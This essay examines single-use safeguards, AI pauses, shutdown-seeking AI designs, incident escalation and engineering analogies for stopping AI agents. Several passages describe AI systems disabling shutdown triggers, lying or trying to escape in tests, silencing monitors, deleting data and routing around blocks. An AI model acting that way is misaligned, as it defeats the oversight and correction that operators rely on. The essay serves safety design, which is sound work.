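Even a well-timed interruption can do harm. As *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) explains, interrupting an agent can rescue a run that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let f be the share of runs that would fail without help, r the share of those that an interruption rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. If the operator interrupts every run, the success rate rises only when

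f × r > (1 − f) × d.

A safeguard that interrupts an agent can become harmful as the agent improves. Suppose interruptions rescue 40% of failing runs and spoil 10% of successful ones. They would raise the success rate of an agent that fails 30% of the time by 5 percentage points, but lower the success rate of one that fails 10% of the time by the same amount.

An operator can do better by interrupting only the runs that seem likely to fail, but accurate predictions don't guarantee a benefit. The study's critic, a model that predicts failure, ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time. Acting on its warnings cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points and left another's almost unchanged. Operators should therefore test the whole intervention on the agent they plan to use, and count its harm against h when deciding whether to act.

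### An AI that wants to be switched off

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it usually can't achieve the goal afterwards. A capable enough system might therefore disable its own shutdown trigger. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers the unusual response of making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second goal. Other philosophers and computer scientists had also explored this idea.

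Developers would place an AI whose goal is to switch itself off behind a deliberately weak barrier, with the off switch on the other side and a much stronger barrier beyond that. An AI with worrying abilities could get past the weak barrier and would immediately switch itself off. A less capable AI couldn't reach the switch, so its best option would be to do the useful work. Hidden tests lose value when models learn to recognise them, but an AI with this goal would try to set off the test.

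The AI's own ability triggers the safeguard, leaving the developers with a system that is off and a warning that it was more capable than they wanted. They might study the event and conclude that it is safe to continue. But Conitzer points out that if they simply restart the AI with a stronger barrier, the original safeguard was pointless. Competing developers could do this repeatedly, accepting a little more risk each time. Even if they fixed each known problem before restarting, they might eventually meet a dangerous ability they hadn't anticipated.

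Conitzer sets out four conditions under which the method would prevent developers from ever building a dangerous AI:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, a lower set is enough to reach the switch.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI immediately switches itself off.
4. Developers then stop building stronger systems.

The conclusion follows easily from these conditions, but each is hard to meet. The first requires developers to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the second rules out sudden jumps in capability. The fourth requires a shutdown to permanently end the development of stronger systems, so this version of the safeguard is single-use by design and works only if nobody resets it.

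The third condition could also fail in several ways. The AI might delay its shutdown to complete its other task, because its earlier training taught it to finish whatever it was given. It might do something drastic to make sure it stayed off. Its training might also have given it a different goal from the one its developers intended. Conitzer also considers whether the AI would waste all its time trying to reach the switch. That seems easier to solve, since a capable AI should give up after a short attempt and turn to useful work.

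The safeguard might also act too late. If an AI went years without reaching the switch, people could come to depend on it for essential services, and a sudden shutdown would then cause serious harm. They could return to an older model, but if the newer one had reached the switch because of a change in the outside world, such as a published discovery, older models might be able to switch themselves off too. To reduce this risk, Conitzer suggests barriers that an AI can get past either immediately or never.

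## Can a pause or a public warning be used up?

A pause in AI development temporarily stops developers from building more powerful models. Some people think the world will eventually need a pause and want to save it for a severe danger, as an operator might save a single-use safeguard. They fear that if governments and companies paused over a minor danger, they would be unable or unwilling to pause again. Similarly, people who hear too many false alarms may stop listening to public warnings.

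### The case for saving a pause

Katja Grace, who is known for surveying AI researchers about the technology's future, describes this view in *AI pause the case for ASAP* in order to reject it. She says many people assume there is a limited amount of "pausing credit", enough for perhaps a few months. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A pause uses up money, a technical lead over rivals and political support.
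2. These recover slowly, if at all.
3. A pause will do more good later, when the danger is greater and researchers have more advanced AI to study and to help them.
4. A pause over a minor danger therefore makes a later, more valuable pause shorter or less likely.

A pause can use up a technical lead. If a company is six months ahead and pauses alone for four, it has about two months left. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, calls a pause timed to make the best use of such a lead "surgical". But the lead shrinks only if rivals keep working. One commenter on Grace's post said they knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months.

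Money seems a weaker reason to wait, since a developer that stops training new models can still sell its existing ones. The main dispute is about political support. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work, argued that the world was far from ready for dangerous models, but that calling for an immediate pause might produce only a partial one, which some countries ignored or which covered large training runs but not other ways of improving a model. If the public then decided that campaigners had raised a false alarm, development could resume faster than before. Another commenter on Grace's post feared a similar backlash, but thought an early pause was about as likely to help a later one as to hinder it.

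The disagreement can be put in one line. Let h be the harm that a pause now would prevent, after subtracting its costs, and H the same for a later pause. Let a be the chance of getting the later pause if nobody pauses now, and b the chance if somebody does. Pausing now is better when

h > (a − b) × H.

Even if a later pause would be worth ten times as much as one now, pausing now is still better than waiting unless it lowers the chance of the later pause by more than ten percentage points. If pausing now raises that chance, there is no reason to hold off for the sake of the later pause.

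### Would a first pause make a second easier?

Grace thinks an early AI pause would make a later one easier. In her view, many people don't support a pause because they believe it is impossible, and seeing one happen would change their minds. She also argues that a first pause would set up the systems needed for a second, and that nobody should attempt something this important for the first time when it matters most. A reader replied that the bigger obstacle is that few people expect AI to become dangerous soon, and that governments could build most of those systems without pausing.

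Both points can be right. Suppose there is a 50% chance of enough support for a pause once the danger is clear, and a 60% chance that governments would then act in time. The chance of a timely pause is 30%. If an early pause cut the chance of enough support to 40%, but practice raised the chance of acting in time to 90%, the chance of a timely pause would rise to 36%. But if preparing without an early pause raised the chance of acting in time to 80% and lost no support, the chance of a timely pause would be 40%. Grace's argument about machinery is therefore strongest if governments won't prepare seriously until they have to carry out a pause.

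Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends this kind of preparation. The think tank wants governments to draft treaties they can adopt quickly in a crisis, agree beforehand on which risks are unacceptable, and define what would trigger their emergency powers at home.

Covid-19 is the obvious test of whether doing something once makes it easier to repeat, but commenters on Grace's post disagreed about what it shows. Scientists learned a lot, but opponents of restrictions have had years to organise. England's repeated lockdowns show only that a second lockdown is possible, not that the first made it easier. One commenter noted that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would barely notice a pause in AI research. That is a fair point about the public, but the companies and investors who would notice have plenty of influence.

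The argument for waiting also assumes that somebody will be able to act when the time comes. Grace doubts that governments can stop development at the exact moment they choose. One commenter listed the steps: winning support, working out how to track computer chips, negotiating, probably negotiating again, and then waiting perhaps two years for the agreement to take effect. Another replied that the US government could order the largest developers to stop and settle the details later, which might achieve 80% of the aim. This seems right for a short national pause, but it doesn't deal with foreign rivals.

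Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI, argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that a clear signal to act may never come. An AI that could take over would have no reason to reveal itself with a clumsy first attempt. A weaker AI might cause a disaster, but people could draw the wrong lesson from it, for example that they need better AI for defence. They also point out that AI models have already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that the response has been "a collective shrug".

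Their explanation of that indifference partly supports the other side. They expect the next escape attempt to get little attention because people have already heard about earlier ones, so weak warnings may wear out the public's interest. They conclude that governments should prepare and act now, since waiting won't restore that interest.

*Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to act as if an uncertain deadline were the earliest possible one. This is sensible when acting early has few downsides. But if an early pause made a later one much less likely, following the advice could leave the world worse off unless the earliest deadline turned out to be the real one.

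Nobody has good evidence on whether b is larger or smaller than a. But support for a pause is unlikely to be a fixed stock. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* expresses doubt about international restraint in practice, though it says political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Such a change would matter far more than anything left over from an earlier campaign.

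### Do people stop believing tornado warnings?

Weather forecasters have tested more thoroughly than anyone in AI whether false alarms make people trust warnings less. About three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences such as the tornado's strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly typical difference between places, went with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

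They also found that earlier warnings prevented about as many deaths as the extra false alarms caused. Forecasters therefore needed better forecasts to reduce casualties, because making warnings easier or harder to trigger wouldn't be enough.

Survey results are less consistent. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that people in US counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But people's beliefs about how often warnings were false did not match the actual rate in their county, so the result is harder to explain by a conscious loss of trust.

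*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither the local false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people would take shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would act.

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought the warning system made more errors, including missed tornadoes, trusted the Weather Service less. Those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would respond to a hypothetical warning. A forecaster who stays silent to protect the service's credibility can therefore damage it if a tornado strikes, while a warning that proves right helps to build trust.

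The casualty study is the most worrying because it measures what happened to people, while surveys mostly record what people say they did or would do. But places with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure, and their data predate smartphone alerts. A moderate loss of response seems plausible. Unlike a melted fuse, though, the warning system still offers protection, since many people take shelter even though most warnings are false.

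The way a warning describes the danger may also matter. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved their decisions. If someone warns of a 10% chance of disaster and it doesn't happen, the warning hasn't been proved wrong, though critics may still say it has.

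The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour, while a pause could cost companies billions of dollars, so people may forgive fewer mistaken pauses. Everyone also soon learns whether a tornado came, but if a pause prevents a disaster, the public sees only that none happened, so the pause can look exactly like a false alarm.

### Deciding in advance what will trigger stronger protections

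One way to protect credibility is to say beforehand what would justify action. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a company promises that if a model acquires a tripwire ability, the company will either have specified protections ready or delay the model. The company then has to pause only if its protections fall behind, so it avoids using up money and support on unnecessary pauses.

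Karnofsky reserves tripwires for abilities that might appear fairly soon and could do great damage, for example by creating a real chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion. He also requires that the protections against them be hard to build, because a company can adopt easy ones straight away. His examples include advising a non-expert on making a biological weapon and dramatically speeding up AI research.

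These abilities are hard to test for. A model that can't answer questions about biological weapons is far from helping someone build one, but a model that answers them well may still be unable to help with the practical work. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests a company could realistically run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeded, the company should assume it may have crossed the tripwire.

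Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It treated the threshold as reached and switched on a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3.

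Classifiers began checking conversations in real time for help with such weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems where the model was stored. If the trigger was a false alarm, the main downsides were the extra work and some blocked questions from legitimate scientists. Acting early did not use up the protection, because the classifiers could still block the next request.

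Turning on the protections used up the threshold as a warning, because a much more dangerous model would then cross it without triggering anything new. Anthropic had already defined a further threshold, at which a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, but it had not yet fully specified the protections for that level. It concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not need them.

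Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3 still distinguishes between help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with new, more destructive ones, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own whenever its protections fall behind. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

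This is the same argument about a technical lead, and it weakened the commitment before anyone had to pause under it. A tripwire gives much less assurance if a company can redefine it when the company gets close than if somebody else enforces it. According to a protest organiser who commented on Grace's post, Anthropic has since written that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers verifiably did the same. That condition would protect Anthropic's lead, but it makes the pause depend on what its rivals do.

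### When should governments warn each other?

Governments face a similar choice after an AI incident. If they wait for proof of serious harm, they may be too late to contain it, but if they alert other countries to every incident, those countries may start to ignore the alerts. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

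Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding how to handle an AI incident. The outcome is "escalate" when countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" when they only need information or support, and "discard" when they need neither.

An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the system is one that the rules cover. Three kinds of incident then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

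- An AI gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone takes a copy of a dangerous model, and nobody has confirmed that it is contained.
- A developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.

The precedent for acting early is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that acting before harm is confirmed is justified when time is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model but not what the thief does with it. Under California's law on advanced AI, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

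For other incidents, the assessor checks for related cases and considers them together. The remaining criteria cover how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether anyone can undo it. A near miss leads to an alert if it could have been severe and the same fault might affect other developers or countries.

Gomez and colleagues lean towards acting early, though they accept that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and reduce confidence in the process. An incident stays under review while investigators find out whether AI was involved, and its first rating assumes the worst irreversible harm consistent with the early reports. Assessors can lower the rating later, but if they dismiss an incident too soon, they may lose the chance to contain it. This reverses the usual argument for saving a safeguard, and it works as long as alerts do little harm and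 officials keep reading them.

Triggers are harder to design for harm that never stops. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger based on whether this harm exists would fire permanently, and officials would learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises abnormally, as financial regulators do with fraud. That requires agreed definitions and continuous data, and most of the data belongs to the developers. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that some state-run influence campaigns leave no trace in any developer's systems, so intelligence agencies and journalists would have to supply the evidence.

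The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, which produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards. One escalation was a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code. One discard was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The ten incidents were mostly well-known and serious, so the results give little indication of how many alerts the criteria would produce in an ordinary year.

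That number would depend heavily on which incidents qualify for escalation, which the paper leaves unclear. In its short summary, an incident outside the immediate triggers must both cause severe harm and spread across borders. In the detailed questions, confirmed harm in two countries is enough, however minor. Incidents involving a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could probably meet the looser test every week.

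## How can an early trigger be kept from leaving a gap?

An early trigger does little damage if something still protects the system afterwards. An operator can reset the safeguard quickly, let it act on only part of the system, keep some uses in reserve, or refill them over time. The operator can also answer small events with weaker measures, add a second safeguard, or keep the system off until the original safeguard is ready again. Engineers have tried all of these on power lines, pressure vessels and aircraft, and have learned how each can fail.

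### Resetting: fuses and reclosers

When lightning or a falling branch causes a short circuit on an overhead power line, a fuse melts and cuts the current. Most of these faults would have ended by themselves (80–90%, by an estimate cited in *Solutions to Common Distribution Protection Challenges*, Blair, Hataway and Mattson, 2016). But because the fuse has melted, customers may wait hours without power until a crew replaces it.

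A recloser is a circuit breaker that resets itself, so a brief fault doesn't use it up. It cuts the power, waits a few seconds and switches it back on. If the fault is still there, it cuts the power again, and after up to three retries it locks open, leaving the power off until someone restores it by hand.

Many power companies also use reclosers to protect the fuses further down the line, a practice called "fuse saving". The recloser first trips before the fuse has time to melt, so a brief fault doesn't use up the fuse. After switching the power back on, the recloser reacts more slowly, so a lasting fault melts the fuse and cuts off only that branch. This doesn't always work, because a strong fault current can melt the fuse before the recloser opens.

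Each retry also sends power back into the fault. On 7 February 2009, in extreme fire weather, a power line fell near Kilmore East in the Australian state of Victoria. A royal commission chaired by Bernard Teague found that the recloser had retried three times, so electricity arced from the fallen line for 3.6 seconds instead of 0.2. The resulting fire killed 119 people. The line served just 20 customers. Expert witnesses said the fire probably wouldn't have started if the retries had been switched off.

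Retries were also less useful than usual on 7 February. Brief faults make up 70–75% of faults on such networks over a year, but they made up only 32% on the main lines in that company's network that day. The commission recommended disabling retries on single-wire rural lines for the six most dangerous weeks of each fire season, and allowing one retry on larger lines on days when the authorities ban all fires.

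The Powerline Bushfire Safety Taskforce's *Final Report* (2011) estimated that newer reclosers on the single-wire lines would cut the chance of starting a fire by about 50% if they tripped fast and stayed off, and by 45% if they retried once and tripped fast again. If the second trip was slow, the reduction would be only 10%. One retry therefore adds little risk, provided the recloser cuts the power quickly when the fault is still there.

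An AI agent's emergency stop could reset itself too, but restarting the agent with full permissions gives it another chance to do whatever triggered the stop. *Combining Fault Mitigation Strategies Substantially Improves Overhead Medium-Voltage Feeder Reliability* (Meisinger, 2017) describes a gentler method for power lines, in which a device tests the line with brief pulses before restoring power, using about 5% of the energy of ordinary retries. Meisinger works for a manufacturer of such equipment, but the principle is sound. Operators could similarly restart an agent with read-only access and return its other permissions once its first commands look normal.

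### Stopping only the affected part

In Meisinger's example, a power line has six side branches with 100 customers each, and every branch has one brief fault and one lasting fault a year. If each fault melts a fuse, customers have a total of 1,200 long outages a year. Small reclosers on the branches halve that number by clearing the brief faults. They also cause only 600 brief interruptions a year, compared with 6,300 under fuse saving, which interrupts the whole line to protect one branch's fuse.

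A local response can still disrupt other parts of the system. When a recloser repeatedly restores power to a faulty line, the voltage sags on neighbouring lines. Motors there draw a surge of current as the voltage recovers, which can trip breakers on healthy lines. Meisinger reports that one power company could attribute 80% of its unexplained substation breaker trips to this.

A stop limited to one tool or file does little good if the fault is in the agent itself, so an operator should stop the whole agent if the same problem appears in another.

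### Graded response: valves and discs

Some pressure vessels have both a relief valve and a rupture disc. The valve opens when the pressure gets too high and closes again when the pressure has fallen. The disc is a thin, single-use membrane that bursts at a set pressure. It reacts faster and opens wider than the valve, but it stays open, so the vessel discharges completely and someone has to replace the disc.

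Fike's *Use of Rupture Discs in Combination with Relief Valves*, a manufacturer's guide, explains how to use a disc and a valve side by side. The valve opens first and relieves ordinary excess pressure. The disc is set to burst at a higher pressure, and does so only if the valve is blocked or can't keep up. If the two settings are too close, the disc may burst when the valve would have been enough. But the disc's setting can't be much higher, because one US code limits the pressure to 116% of what the equipment was designed for.

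A safety valve and a burst disc can release gas at very different rates. *Proposal for safety valve / burst disc set pressures for DFX/DFH* (Gahier, 2020) sets out a preliminary plan for helium-cooled equipment at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. In one unit, the valve would release 10 grams of helium a second. If the insulating vacuum failed, the disc would release 1,000 to 2,000 grams a second, enough to empty the unit's 50 kilograms in under a minute.

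An AI operator can combine a repeatable block with a full stop in the same way. If the block stops working unnoticed, as a valve can clog, minor events grow until they trigger the full stop. So after every full stop, the operator should check why the block didn't deal with the event.

### Reserves and refills: two bottles per engine

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires large aircraft to have two fire-extinguisher discharges available for each engine, each strong enough to work alone, but allows a single discharge for auxiliary power units, the small engines that supply electricity. This rule was still in the code in February 2026. For some smaller aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) accepted a single discharge unless the engine was inside the fuselage. The size of the reserve thus depends partly on how much damage a surviving fire could do.

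On 18 April 2018, an Airbus A330 had an engine fire just after taking off from Atlanta. The crew were supposed to shut off the fuel, isolate the engine and discharge the first extinguisher bottle, then use the second if the warning was still on 30 seconds later. They used both, but the fire burned until firefighters put it out on the runway. Nobody was hurt. Airbus' *Do not Wait to Apply the Engine Fire Procedure*, which appears to describe the same flight, concludes that both bottles worked and that the fire probably reignited. The US accident report, reproduced in Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary DCA18LA163*, found that hydraulic fluid had kept leaking into the engine compartment.

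A reserve safeguard is of little use while the cause of the first trigger remains. If someone is controlling an AI agent with a stolen password, the operator should cancel the password before using another intervention on the agent's commands.

Many intervention budgets refill over time, unlike the bottles, which nobody can refill in flight. Suppose a team can carry out one full investigation every ten days. If it investigates a minor event on day 2, it can investigate again on day 12, in time for a severe event on day 20 but not for one on day 5. If severe events occur at random about once a year, the chance of one during a ten-day gap is only 2.7%, but it is much higher if the minor event was the start of an attack.

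### A second safeguard that is really separate

If two safeguards each miss 10% of severe events and fail independently, both will miss the same event 1% of the time. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, that rises to just over 5%.

Connecting two safeguards can also weaken one of them. CCPS's *Hazards of Relief Devices in Series* (2006), a bulletin for chemical plant workers, describes a rupture disc fitted in front of a relief valve, where it can protect the valve from corrosive contents. The disc bursts when the pressure in the vessel exceeds the pressure behind the disc by, say, 100 pounds per square inch (psi). If a pinhole leak lets 50 psi build up behind it, the disc won't burst until the vessel reaches about 150 psi, and a hose or gasket might fail before then.

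A gauge between the disc and the valve reveals the problem only if someone checks it and understands the reading. Fike considers a gauge alone unsuitable because the hazard could go unnoticed for weeks between checks, and recommends an alarm in the control room.

The detectors in the Atlanta fire were only required to withstand fire for five minutes. The fire disabled them after about ten minutes. The fire warning then turned off, and a red message telling the crew to land as soon as possible turned amber. The crew may have thought the fire was out.

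An AI agent that can change its monitor's settings or logs could also silence the monitor, even by accident. A second monitor should therefore have its own credentials and use different signals, and preferably a different model. If either monitor stops reporting, the operator should treat that as an alarm.

### Staying off until the safeguard is ready

In February 2020, an engine fire extinguisher on a Cessna 404 went off by itself as the aircraft took off near Melbourne. According to ATSB's *Engine fire extinguisher discharge involving a Cessna 404 Titan* (2020), the engine readings were normal, but the crew decided to return. This ended the flight early but avoided continuing with an engine whose extinguisher was empty.

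Failing closed, or stopping the system once its safeguard has been used, is the most reliable way to prevent a gap, but it loses work and doesn't protect the system if someone overrides it. Some systems also can't stop immediately. An aircraft has to land first, and an AI agent may need to finish a payment or a file transfer.

### One agent, four designs

Suppose a company runs an AI agent around the clock for 30 days to maintain its customer records. The agent's work is worth $100 an hour. On day 2 it starts to overwrite some drafts, a minor event that would cost the company $2,000. On day 20 it starts to delete the customer database, a severe event that would cost $500,000. A monitor recognises both events in time, and the company could use any of four designs:

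- **One-time stop:** The stop halts the agent for five hours. Staff then restart the agent without re-arming the stop.
- **Block:** The safeguard refuses the harmful action, and the agent loses 15 minutes finding other work.
- **Budget with a reserve:** An engineer can step in twice in the 30 days, but must keep one of those interventions for a severe event. Each takes three hours.
- **Stop that holds:** The agent stays off for 24 hours while an engineer finds the fault, re-arms the stop and tests it.

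The total loss below is the harm the safeguard lets through plus the lost work.

| Design | Lost work | Harm prevented, minor event first | Total loss, minor event first | Harm prevented, severe event first | Total loss, severe event first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time stop | $500 | $2,000 | $500,500 | $500,000 | $2,500 |
| Block | $50 | $502,000 | $50 | $502,000 | $50 |
| Budget with a reserve | $600 | $502,000 | $600 | $502,000 | $600 |
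| Stop that holds | $4,800 | $502,000 | $4,800 | $502,000 | $4,800 |

The order of events matters only for the one-time stop. If the severe event comes first, a company loses less with the one-time stop than with the stop that holds, and might conclude that re-arming is a waste of time. Re-arming on day 2 keeps the agent off for an extra 19 hours, which costs $1,900 and is worthwhile if the chance of a severe event in the rest of the month is more than about 0.4%.

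The block comes out best only because the example assumes that the agent gives up after one attempt. If the agent tried two other ways to delete the database, each with a 5% chance of getting past the monitor, the company would have a 9.75% chance of losing the database and an expected loss of about $49,000, ten times the expected loss with the stop that holds. The stop that holds is the better choice once the agent has more than about a 1% chance of getting around the block.

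The budget depends on the engineer recognising how bad an event is. If the database deletion looked minor, the engineer could not use the reserved intervention and would already have used the ordinary one on day 2, so the company would lose $500,000. If the deletion came first, the same mistake would cost only $2,000, because the engineer would use the ordinary intervention to save the database and leave the drafts unprotected on day 20.

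A graded response avoids most of these weaknesses. If the company blocks minor actions and, for severe ones, uses the stop that holds, it loses $2,425 of work whichever kind comes first. If the monitor mistakes the severe event for a minor one, the agent still faces a block, so the company has a 9.75% chance of losing the database instead of the certain loss it would face with the budget.

### What operators may object to

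Operators often can't tell how severe an event is while it is happening. In Atlanta, the fire warning disappeared for about a second, which may have made the captain doubt it. Airbus points out that engine readings can also stay normal early in a fire. The crew took 51 seconds to set the engine to idle.

The worst an action could do is usually easier to judge than the harm it will actually do. Deleting a database with no backup is severe whatever the agent's reason, so the company can put it in the top grade beforehand. The company can't list every dangerous action in advance, so the lower grade should use a safeguard that works repeatedly.

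Keeping an intervention in reserve means allowing some minor harm. If the agent began to overwrite another $2,000 of drafts on day 10, the engineer would have to let it happen while still holding an unused intervention. Under the earlier rule for sizing a reserve, that is the right choice if the chance of a severe event in the rest of the month is above 0.4% and the minor event can't grow into a severe one. The people who lose their drafts may still object. Backups would help them more than a smaller reserve would, because restoring a file needn't use up an intervention.

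The most serious objection to a system that fails closed is probably that it tempts people to switch the safeguard off. Ten false alarms in the month would keep the company's agent off for a third of the time. SawStop table saws create a similar temptation. When the blade touches skin, a brake stops it, and the owner must then replace the brake cartridge. ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule* puts the price at $100–150 for a cartridge and $50–200 for a blade. Wet wood can also trigger the brake, so the saws have a bypass that lets builders cut wet timber without the brake's protection.

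The power companies in Victoria had a financial incentive to keep their retries. A former manager at the company responsible for the Kilmore East line told the commission, "With a bushfire mitigation hat on it is an easy decision". He would have decided the other way if he had been thinking of customers. The taskforce's research found that customers would pay 8% more on average for safer lines if the supply stayed as reliable, but only 2% more if it became less reliable.

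The commission concluded that the companies shouldn't make this decision alone. An AI operator could likewise require that any bypass be approved by someone whose work doesn't depend on the agent's output. The bypass should cover as few actions as possible and expire automatically. Restoring the agent faster would also reduce the temptation to bypass the safeguard. If re-arming took two hours instead of 24, ten false alarms would stop the agent for a total of 20 hours instead of ten days.

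### Testing with a second event

Investigators of the Atlanta fire found that neither the airline nor four other US carriers had used simulators to train crews for a fire that kept burning after they had used both extinguisher bottles and the warning had gone out. In their exercises, either the bottles put out the fire or the warning stayed on. The flight landed about 26 minutes after take-off, but later simulator tests showed that a crew could land in about 12.

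An operator who triggers an AI safeguard once and sees it work has tested only the first event. A better test adds a second event straight afterwards:

1. In a copy of the system, send a harmless command that imitates a minor event, and check that the safeguard acts.
2. Let the usual staff respond and restart the system, without telling them what the test is for.
3. Immediately send a harmless imitation of a severe event.
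4. Record whether the safeguard acts again. If it doesn't, record whether the system stays off and whether anyone notices that the safeguard is spent.

This test would have exposed the forgotten switch at the company whose agent deleted the customer database, because the imitation delete command would have run after the restart.

The operator should also send the second event before the restart and halfway through the reset, and repeat the test with the severe event first. Another test sends minor events until the budget runs out, then a severe event that looks minor. Disconnecting the monitor shows whether staff assume the system is safe when the monitor sends nothing.

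Some safeguards can't be tested without using them up. According to University of Texas' *Sawstop PCS31230-TGP252 Tablesaw*, the saw flashes a red light in bypass mode if the wood would have triggered the brake, so the woodworker can check without using up a cartridge. An AI operator can similarly log when a stop would have fired. This tests the detector but not the stop itself, and someone has to remember to turn the stop back on afterwards.

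A few successful tests don't show that a safeguard is reliable. If it stops the second event in all of 30 independent trials, its failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. Software can run that many overnight, but staff who have restarted the system a dozen times will know what to look for. The operator should therefore repeat the full test occasionally and without notice, especially after changing the agent's permissions or the people who restart it.
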